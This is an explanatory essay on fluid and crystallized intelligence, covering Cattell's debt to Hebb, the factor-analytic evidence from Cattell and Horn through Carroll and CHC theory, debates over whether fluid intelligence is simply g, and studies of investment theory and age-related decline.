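# Fluid and crystallized intelligence, and how people and machines discover rules

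## What are fluid and crystallized intelligence?

Fluid and crystallized intelligence are two kinds of mental ability. Fluid intelligence (Gf) is the ability to find and use relations in problems one has not learned how to solve. Crystallized intelligence (Gc) is ability based on previously acquired skills, habits and knowledge. The psychologist Raymond Cattell published the two terms in 1943. He owed more to a colleague, Donald Hebb, than he later admitted.

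A vocabulary question, a standard measure of crystallized intelligence (Gc), might ask which word means nearly the same as *frugal*: generous, thrifty, fragile or hungry. Someone who knows the word can answer at once, but thinking longer doesn't help someone who doesn't know it. A figure series, a standard measure of fluid intelligence (Gf), might show a triangle with one dot inside it, then a square with two dots, then a pentagon with three, and ask what comes next. Hardly anyone has already learned the answer, so test-takers have to notice that each figure gains a side and a dot, and then draw a hexagon with four dots.

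Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018), in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, call fluid abilities general because a person can apply them to any new abstract problem, and crystallized abilities specific because each requires particular knowledge from the surrounding culture. New World Encyclopedia's *Raymond Cattell* quotes Cattell's similar explanation of the terms. He describes fluid ability as something a person can direct to almost any problem, and crystallized ability as a set of separate areas of skill, where damage to one area can leave the others intact.

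The same test item can call on either fluid or crystallized intelligence. John Horn, Cattell's student and later his collaborator, gave an example. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear one shoe. Half of the others go barefoot, and the rest wear two shoes. How many shoes are there? A student who knows algebra lets x be the number of one-legged patients and writes x + 2 × ½(100 − x), which equals 100 whatever x is. A child who has never learned algebra may see that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, as the one-legged ones do, so there must be 100 shoes. An examiner who sees only the answer can't tell whether the test-taker used a learned method or found the relation.

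The same difficulty arises with machines. A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network trained to predict text. Its developers adjust the many numbers inside it, called weights, until it predicts a huge body of writing well. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. If the model gets the shoe problem right, it may have worked out the answer, or the problem may have appeared in its training text.

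### Rules, correlations and the general factor

Solving the figure series takes two kinds of reasoning. Getting from the three figures to the rule "one more side, one more dot" is induction, which means inferring something general from particular examples. Getting from the rule to the hexagon is deduction, which means working out what must be true if the rule is true. Induction can't guarantee that the rule is right, because more than one rule always fits the examples. The numbers 2, 4, 8 may continue with 16, if each number doubles the last, or with 14, if the steps grow by two each time. Psychologists use the term "rule induction" for inferring a general rule from examples in order to apply it to a new case, and most tests of fluid intelligence require a good deal of it.

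A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. If people who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on figure series, the correlation is positive, and the closer the match, the nearer it is to +1. If one score doesn't help predict the other, the correlation is about 0. Nearly all tests of mental ability correlate positively with each other, even when they look as different as the two items above.

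The English psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by proposing that each score reflects both a general factor, g, which all the tests share, and a specific factor, s, which belongs to that test alone. He compared g to the energy of the intellect and s to its engines, though Ghisletta and Lecerf remark that many scholars remember only g. Statistically, g is the single factor that accounts for much of the correlation among mental tests, but the statistics don't show why the tests correlate. They might all draw on one power, or on several abilities that happen to develop together in childhood. Cattell and Hebb eventually took opposite sides on that question.

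Most psychologists now accept both g and narrower abilities. Macmillan's *What Is Intelligence?*, a textbook chapter, describes a hierarchy with one very general ability at the top, a small set of abilities in the middle and many specific ones at the bottom. The hierarchy is based on John Carroll's 1993 reanalysis of data from more than 130,000 people. Fluid and crystallized intelligence belong to the middle level. In 1940 the choice between g and narrower abilities seemed starker, and Cattell at first firmly favored g.

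### Cattell's reasons for splitting adult intelligence

The standard intelligence tests of Cattell's day were the Binet scale, which Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon made in 1905 for Paris schoolchildren, and its American descendant, the Stanford-Binet. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, recounts that Cattell objected to such tests because scores depended on verbal skill and schooling, and so on social position. In response, he built a "culture-free" test that had no verbal material and used worked examples instead of spoken instructions. It was meant to measure g directly. His interest was political as well as scientific, since he had argued for eugenics since the 1930s and used his intelligence research to support it.

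The problem was worse when testing adults. In his 1943 paper, "The Measurement of Adult Intelligence", Cattell reviewed 44 existing tests and found them heavily verbal, culturally biased and often unreliable. Ghisletta and Lecerf add that most were designed for college students. Such tests may work tolerably for children with the same schooling, but they work much less well for adults who left school decades ago and have since done different kinds of work.

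The scores also showed that abilities rise together in children, but in adults some decline with age and after brain injury while others hold up. A single general ability, g, could not easily explain why only some of them decline.

Cattell's answer was that adult capacity is of two kinds. Fluid ability is a purely general power to perceive relations "between any fundaments, new or old", where fundaments are simply the things that a relation connects: two words, say, or two shapes. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines, and Cattell tied it to the action of the whole cortex. He also held it responsible for the correlations among children's tests, and among those adult tests that demand speed or adaptation to something new. Crystallized ability consists of habits of discrimination "long established in a particular field". Fluid ability built those habits in the first place, but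 they no longer need any insight to run. (That fluid ability builds crystallized ability later became a theory of its own, the investment theory.)

In Cattell's view, every intelligence test measures a mixture of fluid and crystallized ability, in proportions that change with age. A twelve-year-old's score mostly reflects fluid ability, while the best parts of a sixty-year-old's score reflect crystallized ability, which earlier fluid ability left behind. In a draft of the passage, he compared crystallized ability to a "dead coral formation", whose outline shows how far the living process once reached. He used the same image to explain brain injury. An adult who loses one set of habits keeps the others, but the loss is hard to repair because the fluid ability that built those habits has declined.

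### Hebb's patients

Brown points out that Cattell had never discussed brain injury in his earlier papers on intelligence, but it was central to the work of Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist. From 1937 to 1939, Hebb worked at the Montreal Neurological Institute with the surgeon Wilder Penfield, who removed parts of patients' frontal or temporal lobes to stop epileptic seizures. Hebb studied how the operations affected the patients' minds.

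Losing frontal lobe tissue seemed to have little effect on the usual tests. Hebb first examined four people between five weeks and nine years after surgery that removed the left frontal lobe. None showed a clear drop in IQ, and one of them, who scored 160, went on to medical school. But only one of the four had taken the test before the operation, which weakens this evidence. Another patient, K.M., lost large parts of both frontal lobes, and his Stanford-Binet IQ rose from 83 to 94. Hebb later attributed the gain to the removal of scarred tissue that had been disturbing the rest of the brain. He and Penfield were sure that so large a loss must have done some harm, and concluded that the tests could not detect it.

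Hebb got the clue from a patient called R.M. Penfield had removed R.M.'s right temporal lobe when R.M. was 22, and Hebb tested him at 30 with a battery of tests instead of a single scale. R.M. scored one and a half standard deviations above the mean on the language tests, higher than about 93% of people. He scored below the mean on block designs, mazes and other nonverbal tests, and completely failed one of them, the Feature Profile test. Anyone who had only talked to him, or had given him only the Stanford-Binet, would have judged his intelligence intact.

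Hebb then compared people whose brains were injured in adulthood with people whose brains were injured at birth. Adults injured outside the speech areas tended to keep their vocabulary while other abilities dropped. People with birth injuries were poor at both. So an injury that barely affects an adult's vocabulary can prevent a child from ever acquiring a normal one. Hebb granted that this argument had a gap, because the known birth injuries might have been mostly to the speech areas. But he had an explanation that fitted the pattern well. Solving a problem for the first time takes more intellectual power than solving similar problems once one has seen the principle, so people with brain damage may still be able to use skills they could no longer learn.

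In a talk in September 1941 and a paper in February 1942, Hebb concluded that intellectual development has two parts, which he labelled A and B. A is direct intellectual power, which comes from the maturing of the nervous system, peaks around the start of adolescence and then slowly declines. B is the set of lasting changes that A brings about: routine ways of dealing with common problems, and new ways of seeing. In the talk, he described part of adult intelligence as a "store of solutions".

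He wrote that the contrast is between the capacity to develop new patterns of response and the working of patterns already developed, "not between intelligence and knowledge". Many popular accounts miss this when they describe crystallized intelligence as a collection of facts. A mechanic who can tell at once, by listening, what is wrong with an engine is using B, and few people would call that mere knowledge or deny that it is intelligent.

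### The letters of 1941

Hebb's A and B are similar enough to Cattell's fluid and crystallized ability that Hebb himself wondered who had the idea first. Brown used letters in Hebb's papers at McGill University to reconstruct the events, which took place over less than two months.

Cattell and Hebb both attended the American Psychological Association meeting in Evanston, Illinois, that September. They discussed Hebb's theory on the evening of 4 September, and the next day Cattell and then Hebb gave talks. On 22 September Cattell sent Hebb two typed pages that he meant to add to a paper. In them he defined fluid and crystallized ability in nearly the words he later published, and in his covering letter he called this a hypothesis that had "developed partly as a result of our talk".

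Hebb replied unhappily the next day that Cattell's hypothesis duplicated his own in different words, though he liked the coral analogy. George Humphrey, the head of Hebb's department at Queen's University in Ontario, was blunter. He told Cattell that hundreds of psychologists had heard Hebb present the theory, and that Cattell would damage his own reputation if he published without crediting Hebb.

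Cattell only gradually acknowledged how much he owed Hebb. On 25 September he assured Hebb that he wanted to credit him fairly. A day later he told Humphrey that he and Hebb had converged independently, that he had two thirds of the picture before Hebb supplied the rest, and that Hebb had perhaps only implied what he himself made explicit. Hebb then sent Cattell the typescript of the talk with the relevant sentences underlined. On 8 October Cattell conceded that Hebb had "quite explicitly stated" about two thirds of the generalizations in the hypothesis, and withdrew his remark that he had made explicit what Hebb only implied.

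After that the correspondence turned friendly. Hebb helped edit the disputed section and looked forward to settling minor points over a glass of beer. In the 1943 paper, Cattell wrote that Hebb had "independently" stated two thirds of the theory, and listed where his own view differed. Two of the differences were substantive. Cattell identified the fluid factor with g among children, which Hebb had not done. Cattell also thought that children's test scores correlate because fluid ability is a single power, whereas Hebb thought that separate abilities merely mature at the same pace.

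Forty years later Cattell described the episode as a coincidence, saying that Hebb had reached the position through physiology and he had reached it through factor analysis. Brown rejects this account, concluding that the theory was Hebb's idea under another name and that psychologists should call it the Hebb-Cattell theory. Horn had defended Cattell on other grounds in 1966, arguing that Hebb's A is a physiological potential that no test of behaviour can measure, while fluid and crystallized ability both correspond to specific kinds of test.

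Horn's argument fits Hebb's later work better than his work of 1941. By 1949 Hebb described A as an innate potential that nobody observes directly, and he insisted that A and B were two meanings of the word "intelligence" rather than two abilities existing side by side. But in the 1942 paper, one of the two factors that affect a test score is *present* intellectual power, the power to reason and invent, which is very close to fluid ability.

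Brown has the better case on the central distinction. Hebb had it in a manuscript that colleagues had read by June 1941, nobody has found an earlier version by Cattell, and Cattell's first letter admits Hebb's influence. But "renamed" seems too strong for the whole theory. Cattell told Humphrey that he had already discussed his own evidence with other psychologists, and since the text of his Evanston talk has not been found, nobody can check how far he had developed his ideas. The best evidence for Cattell comes from Hebb, who wrote on 11 October that he had found no way to reconcile g with the clinical facts until the two of them talked. That link to g let later psychologists look for the two abilities in ordinary test scores, without studying brain injuries.

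Cattell first set out the theory in writing in 1943, though some reference works still get the date wrong. Simply Psychology's *Fluid Intelligence vs. Crystallized Intelligence*, for example, says he first proposed it in 1963. Cattell added to the confusion by tracing the theory at various times to 1940, 1941 and 1942. Carroll checked the 1940 paper and the abstract of the 1941 talk and found the theory in neither, and Ghisletta and Lecerf also treat the 1943 paper as the first written account. The first real test came in 1963, after Cattell had left the idea on the shelf, as Horn put it, for twenty years. He gave a set of tests to 277 schoolchildren and used factor analysis, a method that explains the correlations among many tests by a few unobserved variables, to see whether two general abilities would emerge.

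## Do test scores support two kinds of intelligence?

Factor analysis starts with a table of correlations among tests and infers factors that could have produced them. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly the test depends on that factor. Suppose a figure series loads 0.8 and a matrix puzzle loads 0.7 on the same factor, and the two tests have nothing else in common. Their correlation should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the factor, so here the factor accounts for 64% of the variation in the figure series. The other 36% comes from whatever is specific to that test and from chance.

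If the matrix puzzle is replaced with a vocabulary test that loads 0.7 on a second factor, and the two factors correlate 0.5, the expected correlation between the tests drops to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28, because their link runs through both factors. A single correlation of 0.28 can't show that there are two factors, since one factor with loadings of 0.7 and 0.4 would give the same figure. But twelve tests have 66 correlations among them. If the tests form two sets of six, with strong correlations within each set and much weaker ones between the sets, no single factor will reproduce all 66.

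Researchers can run factor analysis on the factors themselves if they correlate. Two factors that correlate 0.5 might both depend on a higher one, called a second-order factor. Each would have a loading of about 0.71 on it, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone described seven "primary mental abilities", among them verbal, spatial and numerical ability, and these turned out to correlate. A follower of Spearman would expect one second-order factor, g, to explain those correlations, but Cattell expected two.

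In factor analysis, the analyst can rotate the factors, which changes the loadings but leaves the predicted correlations exactly the same, much as turning the grid on a map changes the towns' coordinates without moving the towns. The correlations therefore can't determine which rotation to use. Thurstone proposed choosing the one with "simple structure", in which each test loads on as few factors as possible. This rule is sensible, but analysts impose it on the data rather than derive it from them.

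### Two studies by the founders

Cattell argued that no experiment so far could settle whether there were one or two general factors, because none had the right mix of tests for a clear rotation at the second level. He designed his 1963 study to fill this gap, testing 277 boys and girls in the seventh and eighth grades. Revelle (2021), in *12 cognitive variables from Cattell (1963)*, lists the ability tests they took. Eight came from Thurstone: two verbal, two spatial, two reasoning and two numerical. The other four were the subtests of Cattell's own culture-fair test, which used series, classification, matrices and topology (problems about which shapes lie inside or across others). Cattell also included personality measures, because an ability factor should have loadings near zero on them, which helps to fix its position.

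Two general factors emerged. The culture-fair subtests loaded mainly on the fluid factor, and the verbal and numerical tests loaded mainly on the crystallized factor. This result went beyond the 1943 theory in one respect, because that theory had attributed the correlations among children's tests to fluid ability alone.

The design had a weakness, though. All the culture-fair subtests use figures and come from the same test, so part of what they share could be their format. Lloyd Humphreys, who had taught Horn at Illinois, soon challenged the experiment in the same journal with *Critique of Cattell's "Theory of Fluid and Crystallized Intelligence"* (1967). He objected even more harshly to factor analysis in general, as Horn explained at a symposium for Humphreys's retirement, in a chapter of Linn's *Intelligence* (1989). Humphreys thought that factor analysts were slicing smoke, because anyone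 can create an almost unlimited number of tests through small changes in design, and whether an ability appears as a first-order or a second-order factor depends on how densely the battery covers that area. A single vocabulary test may have no factor to itself, while ten word tests of various kinds will produce several verbal factors with a broader verbal factor above them. Lubinski (2004) found a related theme throughout Humphreys's writings, that scores can behave statistically as one thing without being one thing psychologically.

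Horn said he had no fundamental disagreement with any of this. He answered that an investigator can choose tests and people to make a prediction that might fail, and can then check whether the resulting factors relate differently to other things, such as age. On that view, a single study with twelve tests settles little, and it matters more whether the same factors appear across many studies.

In 1966, Horn and Cattell published a larger study, with 297 participants, which led Cattell to refine his theory, bringing it closer to Thurstone's many abilities. Schneider (2025), in *Horn & Cattell (1966)*, reanalyzed the study's correlations with modern methods, leaving out the personality measures because they cluttered the results. He extracted one factor, then two, and so on up to five.

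| Number of factors | What they look like |
|---|---|
| 1 | A general factor, with high loadings for reasoning tests and lower ones for speeded tests |
| 2 | Fluid and crystallized ability, as in the original theory |
| 3 | The same two, plus general speed |
| 4 | Fluid ability divides into reasoning (Gf) and visual processing (Gv) |
| 5 | Speed divides into processing speed (Gs) and fluency of retrieval from memory (Gr) |

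Schneider used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method keeps a factor only if it accounts for more of the variation in scores than a factor from random numbers would. It suggested four factors, perhaps five, so two is not the best count even in the founders' own data. Cattell's original fluid factor also turns out to have been a blend of reasoning and the ability to picture shapes and rotate them in the mind. The four- and five-factor solutions agree with the present scheme of abilities, and Schneider is one of that scheme's main developers. But the agreement is still some evidence for the scheme, because the founders collected the correlations he used long before it existed.

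### Carroll's survey and the CHC scheme

The best way to answer the objection that the divisions between abilities are arbitrary is to analyze many datasets and see whether the same divisions recur. John Carroll did this for his 1993 survey, reanalyzing more than 460 datasets from other people's studies. His hierarchy has eight broad abilities between the narrow abilities and g: fluid intelligence, crystallized intelligence, memory and learning, visual perception, auditory perception, retrieval, general cognitive speed and processing speed.

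The two lines of work had already met in 1985, when Horn presented the extended fluid-crystallized theory at a meeting about revising an American test battery, the Woodcock-Johnson, and Carroll was in the audience. Carroll later called Horn and Cattell's model the best-founded approach available, though he thought it needed g. In the late 1990s the psychologist Kevin McGrew combined the two schemes into what became Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. It has about ten broad abilities (counts vary) and at least sixty narrow ones, such as induction, which falls within Gf. CHC theory has been influential, and most major intelligence tests now follow it to some extent, but that isn't evidence that it is true.

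In CHC theory, Gf and Gc are two of about ten broad abilities. They remain prominent partly because Cattell and Horn gave them so much attention. Cattell, Horn and Carroll, for whom the theory is named, disagreed about its top level, g. Carroll thought the evidence for g was overwhelming, Horn rejected g, and Cattell was not hostile to it.

Carroll's view of g was also unusual. In the usual higher-order model, g affects test scores only through broad abilities. For example, g affects Gf, which in turn affects the score on a matrix test. *John Carroll's Views on Intelligence* (Beaujean, 2015) shows from Carroll's writings that he came to prefer the bi-factor model, in which g and the other abilities affect tests directly and independently, and differ only in how many tests they affect. Carroll gave the example of a test that loads 0.6 on g, 0.5 on fluid intelligence, 0.4 on a verbal factor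 and 0.3 on an induction factor. Because the factors are independent, the squared loadings can be added as shares of the variation in scores. g accounts for 36%, fluid intelligence for 25%, the verbal factor for 16% and the induction factor for 9%. "Fluid intelligence" has a narrower meaning here than in the higher-order model, because it excludes the part of reasoning ability that g accounts for.

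*Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* applied confirmatory factor analysis to selected datasets from Carroll's collection. In this method, the analyst states in advance which tests load on which factors, then checks the prediction against the correlations. The paper concluded that Carroll had probably extracted too many broad factors from most of the datasets, and that nearly all the broad factors had little or no interpretive value beyond that of g. This is a problem for a school psychologist who reads a great deal into the gap between a child's Gf score and overall score. It is less damaging to the distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence, because there is a particular reason why Gf might seem to vanish once g is in the model.

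### Is fluid intelligence just g?

In the 1980s the Swedish researcher Jan-Eric Gustafsson argued that Gf and g are the same factor. Spearman's description of g as the ability to grasp relations closely resembled Horn and Cattell's description of Gf. In a series of analyses, Gustafsson found that Gf correlated perfectly with the higher-order g factor, or as nearly perfectly as the data could show.

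Kvist and Gustafsson (2007), in *The relation between fluid intelligence and the general factor*, give the clearest evidence for this and a reason why other studies may miss it. They analysed scores on seventeen tests from 3,570 adults whom the Swedish employment service had tested for vocational training. Their model had four broad factors with g above them. In the whole group, Gf loaded 0.83 on g, which is high but clearly below 1. Gc loaded 0.80, speed 0.61 and visual ability 0.55.

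They then divided the participants into those who had gone to primary school in Sweden, elsewhere in Europe (with a few other Western countries), or in the rest of the world. Within the three groups, Gf loaded 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98 on g, none significantly different from 1, while Gc loaded between 0.63 and 0.80. The difference comes from the Swedish-language tests. The non-European immigrants scored 3.4 standard deviations below the Swedish-schooled group on Gc but only 0.4 below on Gf. Pooling everyone therefore made a difference in schooling and language look like a difference in ability, which lowered Gf's loading on g.

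If the result holds, the theory of two intelligences becomes a theory of one general ability plus several more specialized ones, of which Gc is the best known. Cattell began with a similar view, identifying the fluid factor with g in children. The result would also explain why so little variance is left for Gf to explain once g is in the model. In one version of Kvist and Gustafsson's analysis that removed g first, no separate Gf factor remained.

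Carroll did not find a perfect relation between Gf and g when he reanalyzed Gustafsson's 1984 data, and a study he published in 2003 came close without quite showing one. Kvist and Gustafsson reply that Carroll's exploratory method failed to pick out an induction factor in the first case, and that in the second he pooled people from kindergarten age to adulthood, who had had very different opportunities to learn. Both replies are plausible, but the second is a suggestion for a new analysis that they did not carry out. Nobody seems to dispute the weaker finding that Gf is the closest to g of all the broad abilities, which Carroll's survey also supports.

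Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) point out in *More than "just 1 g"?* that vocabulary and similar tests regularly have the highest loadings on g, although the Gc factor is further from g than the Gf factor is. This is surprising if g is fluid reasoning, because one would then expect matrix puzzles and figure series to be the best single measures of it. Both findings can be true if matrix tests measure Gf less well than vocabulary tests measure Gc. Suppose Gf loads 0.98 on g but a matrix test loads only 0.6 on Gf. The matrix test's loading on g is then 0.98 × 0.6, or about 0.59. If Gc loads 0.8 on g and a vocabulary test loads 0.85 on Gc, the vocabulary test's loading on g is 0.68. Kvist and Gustafsson cite Swedish work in which scores on reasoning and spatial tests did depend more on factors specific to each test than scores on verbal tests did. If fluid intelligence is measured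 with only one kind of puzzle, a good part of the score will therefore reflect factors specific to that puzzle.

### Horn's case against g

Horn thought the search for g, the general ability measured by IQ tests, was a mistake, and he wanted scientists to abandon the concept. In his 1989 chapter he compared g to a dinner. People can make a good dinner from many different ingredients, and no single standard ranks all dinners. Test batteries likewise mix different abilities in different proportions, and psychologists call every mixture "intelligence". Any set of positively correlated tests produces a first factor, and its size mostly reflects how much the tests overlap.

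Horn had some data to support him. He and his colleagues had tested 154 seven-year-olds, all of whom had been in intensive care as newborns, and found six broad factors that correlated only weakly. The highest correlation was 0.39, and the correlation between Gf and Gc was 0.19. For the Swedish-schooled adults in Kvist and Gustafsson's study, the loadings imply a correlation between Gf and Gc of 0.98 × 0.80, or about 0.78. Some of the gap must come from the methods. Horn's analysis let many tests load on two or three factors at once, and what the tests share in that way no longer shows up as a correlation between the factors. His sample was also small and unusual. The 0.19 is therefore weak evidence that fluid and crystallized ability are nearly unrelated, but it does illustrate how much the correlation depends on the analyst's choices.

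Horn's complaint about mixtures has better support. Kvist and Gustafsson describe a study by Ashton and Lee in which crystallized tests had the highest loadings on the first factor when the battery contained several of them, but not when it contained only one, as Horn would predict. But Johnson and colleagues found in 2004 that estimates of g from three different batteries correlated perfectly. The two results are compatible if the three batteries were large and varied enough for such imbalances to average out. In that case, Horn's objection is a strong one against treating the first factor of a short or one-sided battery as g, but is weaker against a second-order factor from a broad battery.

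### Words and shapes

Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard challenged the theory on different grounds in 2005, in a paper with the words "not fluid and crystallized" in its title. They fitted three models to scores from one very large battery of tests: the fluid-crystallized model, Carroll's model, and that of the British psychologist Philip Vernon, who had divided abilities below g into a verbal-educational group and a spatial-mechanical one. Vernon's model fitted best. Adding factors for memory and for image rotation (turning objects over in the mind) improved the fit further. The final model has three broad abilities under g: verbal, perceptual and image rotation (VPR).

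Cattell's theory and the VPR model disagree about why scores on some tests correlate more strongly than scores on others. In Cattell's theory, the main division is between problems people have learned to solve and problems they have not. In the VPR model, it is between tests that use words and tests that use shapes. Ordinary batteries make it hard to distinguish these divisions, since most of their tests of acquired knowledge use words and many of their tests of novel reasoning use figures. Cattell's 1963 battery had the same problem.

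Major, Johnson and Deary (2012) ran the comparison again on Project TALENT, a survey that tested some 400,000 American high school students in 1960. They used a broad selection of 37 tests, which included tests of specific knowledge, and a narrower selection of 22. The VPR model again fitted best. A second win on new data deserves more weight than the first, because anyone can improve a model's fit by adding factors after seeing the results. Horn had warned that such tinkering removes the basis for strong statistical conclusions. (Kvist and Gustafsson also added three paths to their model before they accepted it.)

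Still, high school students are a poor group for testing Cattell's distinction. He proposed it because some abilities decline in adults while others hold up, and students of nearly the same age can't show that. The Swedish results also don't fit a simple division into words and shapes, and the Gf factor there isn't skill with pictures. Its strongest markers were two number-series tests, with loadings of 0.81 and 0.87, while Raven's matrices, which consist entirely of figures, loaded only 0.59 on Gf and 0.24 on visual ability.

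The two camps also agree more about g than the title of the 2005 paper suggests, because g is very closely related to nonverbal reasoning in both models. As Kvist and Gustafsson note, g in the VPR model correlated 0.99 with the perceptual factor, which was based mainly on complex spatial and reasoning tests. In the same data, Gf loaded 1.00 on g in the model based on Carroll's.

### Correlations without a general cause

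None of this shows that g, or Gf, is a real thing in the mind. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist and critic of Spearman, saw this problem early in the twentieth century. If the mind had 100 small, independent processes and each test drew on 50 of them at random, any two tests would share about 25 processes, so their scores would correlate about 0.5. Factor analysis of twenty such tests would give one strong general factor, on which every test would load about 0.71, even though this imaginary mind has no general process.

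Statisticians distinguish reflective factors, which cause the measurements used to infer them, from formative factors, which are calculated from the measurements. A fever is reflective because it raises the reading on every thermometer, which is why the readings agree. Social class, measured by adding up income, education and occupation, is formative. A pay rise increases the total, but the total doesn't cause the pay rise. Spearman treated g as reflective, a cause of the correlations between test scores. Several more recent theories treat it as formative, so that g summarizes the correlations without causing them.

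Mutualism, which the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed in 2006, is a theory of this kind. It holds that abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow harder explanations, and a child who reasons better can guess more new words from their context. Over the years the abilities come to correlate, and a general factor appears that was not there at birth. Hebb had also explained the correlations in children without a single power, but in his account the separate abilities matured at the same pace without helping each other.

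Process overlap theory, proposed by Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway in 2016, is closer to Thomson's idea. It holds that each test item requires several processes. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes, while others, such as controlling attention and holding information in working memory, are needed for almost every kind of item. Tests correlate because they require some of the same processes. Reasoning with unfamiliar material relies most on the widely shared processes, so the theory correctly predicts that Gf is closest to g. Mutualism in its basic form does not predict this. Sarraf and colleagues object that mutualism treats abilities as a network without levels, so it does not explain why the Gf factor is closest to g while vocabulary tests have the highest loadings. They propose two general factors, a formative one associated mainly with Gc and a reflective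 one associated mainly with Gf. They report support from genetic data but describe the separation between the factors there as weak.

Factor analysis can't show which of these accounts is right. Thomson's random sampling and Spearman's single energy can produce exactly the same table of correlations, as can some models in which abilities cause each other. Comparing how well models fit may rule out the worse-fitting ones, but not those that fit equally well. Factors also describe only how members of a population differ, whether they are schoolchildren, job applicants or, in some recent studies, AI models. If everyone had exactly the same working memory, no factor for it would appear, although nobody could solve a matrix puzzle without it.

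The correlations support a fairly modest conclusion. In many datasets, tests of reasoning with new material and tests of acquired knowledge form separate clusters, but these clusters correlate with each other, and there are other clusters too. Horn insisted that factor studies alone could never establish more than this, and that the case for separate abilities also needed other kinds of evidence, above all evidence about how the abilities develop. Studying development requires testing the same people more than once, to find out whether those who reason well at one age go on to learn more by the next.

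## Does fluid intelligence build crystallized intelligence?

Cattell thought that fluid intelligence (Gf) builds crystallized intelligence (Gc), and psychologists call his account of how this happens investment theory. He developed it partly to explain a statistical result. According to Kvist and Gustafsson, the conventional view was that Gc should coincide with the general factor g, but Gf had the higher loading in four early studies. Cattell concluded that g is "historical" fluid ability, meaning the fluid ability people had in earlier years, when they were learning the material now on the tests.

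According to the theory, a child starts with a single general ability to perceive relations, which depends mainly on genes and the maturing of the brain. The child applies this ability to reading, arithmetic and anything else that takes understanding. Cattell wrote that the rate of learning in such fields will "depend appreciably on his level of fluid intelligence". Time, interest, memory, good teaching and prior knowledge also affect how much the child learns.

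The result is a set of lasting skills, such as vocabulary. People learn most new words by working out the meaning from context. A child who hears that a *frugal* aunt reuses her tea bags can infer roughly what the word means, and may still know it fifty years later without having to infer it again. This is why Cattell compared such skills to a dead coral formation.

What people learn also changes with age. *Processes Underlying the Relation between Cognitive Ability and Curiosity with Academic Performance* explains that Gc consists largely of the school curriculum up to adolescence and afterwards depends on each person's job and interests. Tucker-Drob and Salthouse (2008) write that different abilities should therefore become less closely related as children grow up. The change in what people learn also makes the theory hard to test in adults, because a vocabulary test may cover a good part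 of what a 15-year-old has learned but misses most of what a nurse or a carpenter has learned by 50.

### Ages of peak performance

If Gf builds Gc, then Gc should peak later. Suppose fluid ability rises steadily from birth to 100 units at age 20, then falls by one unit a year. Each year a person gains new skill equal to a tenth of their current fluid ability, and forgets 2% of the skill they already have. At 20 they gain 10 units a year and lose fewer than 2, so their skill keeps growing even as their fluid ability starts to fall. Skill peaks at about age 69, when the yearly gain has fallen to match the yearly loss. These rates are invented, and the age of the peak depends heavily on them. It is about 53 if people forget 4% a year and about 84 if they forget 1%, so the theory predicts that Gc peaks after Gf, but not at what age.

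Processing speed and short-term memory peak before vocabulary, which is the order we would expect if fluid intelligence builds crystallized intelligence. *When does cognitive functioning peak?* (Hartshorne and Germine, 2015) used data from 48,537 people tested online and the published norms of standard IQ and memory tests. Processing speed peaked at 18 or 19, according to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, while short-term memory improved until 25 and began to decline at around 35. Vocabulary peaked in the late 60s or early 70s, much later than researchers had previously thought, according to MinnPost (2015).

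Research on aging, including *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, often counts speed and short-term memory as fluid abilities, though neither is reasoning. In one of the earliest large studies that did test reasoning, Jones and Conrad gave the US Army's First World War tests to 1,191 people aged 10 to 60. *Cognition in Healthy Aging* reports that age made only a small difference to scores on general information and on antonyms and synonyms, but a larger one to scores on number series and verbal analogies. Cattell's distinction can explain this result, but a division of abilities into words and shapes can't, because verbal analogies consist entirely of words.

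Some of the decline in Gf scores may only be a loss of speed, because most Gf tests have time limits. Ghisletta and Lecerf describe a 1936 study in which Lorge gave eleven tests to 142 adults aged 20 to over 70. Scores fell more steeply with age on timed tests than on untimed ones.

All these studies are cross-sectional, meaning they compare people of different ages at one time. Longitudinal studies, which retest the same people over many years, usually find that reasoning declines later. K. Warner Schaie's Seattle Longitudinal Study, which began in 1956, found little average decline before about 60.

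The two designs disagree because they are biased in opposite directions. In a cross-sectional study, differences between generations look like effects of aging. If people born ten years later scored three points higher at every age (and average scores did rise for much of the twentieth century), 70-year-olds would score 15 points below 20-year-olds even if nobody's ability changed with age. A longitudinal study avoids this problem, but people do better on a test they have taken before, and those who are declining fastest tend to drop out. Someone who loses two points over seven years but gains two from having taken the test before will seem not to have changed. Reasoning probably starts to decline at an age between the two estimates.

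In both designs, vocabulary holds up longer than reasoning. *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence* (2026) gives the usual current summary: processing speed falls almost in a straight line from early adulthood, reasoning and working memory decline at an accelerating rate, and vocabulary grows until the 60s.

This is good evidence that Gf and Gc are different, but weak evidence that Gf builds Gc. People meet new words all their lives, so vocabulary would peak late even if fluid ability played no part in learning them. A stricter test of investment theory is its prediction that people with more fluid ability at one age will learn more than others in the following years.

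### Which ability grows first in children

Researchers test this prediction by checking whether children's initial Gf predicts the *change* in their Gc, after controlling for initial Gc. If Cattell was right, it should, and initial Gc should have little effect on later Gf. A single round of testing can't show which ability builds the other, because the two would correlate either way.

Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, found eight longitudinal studies of young people that measured Gf, Gc and some trait such as curiosity or interest. Seven were German and one was Chinese. Most of the studies that tested whether Gf predicted gains in Gc found that it did, but in one, pupils with higher Gf gained less.

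They then tested 341 pupils in grades 7 to 9 at four academically selective German schools, at the beginning and end of a school year. Neither Gf nor Gc significantly predicted gains in the other.

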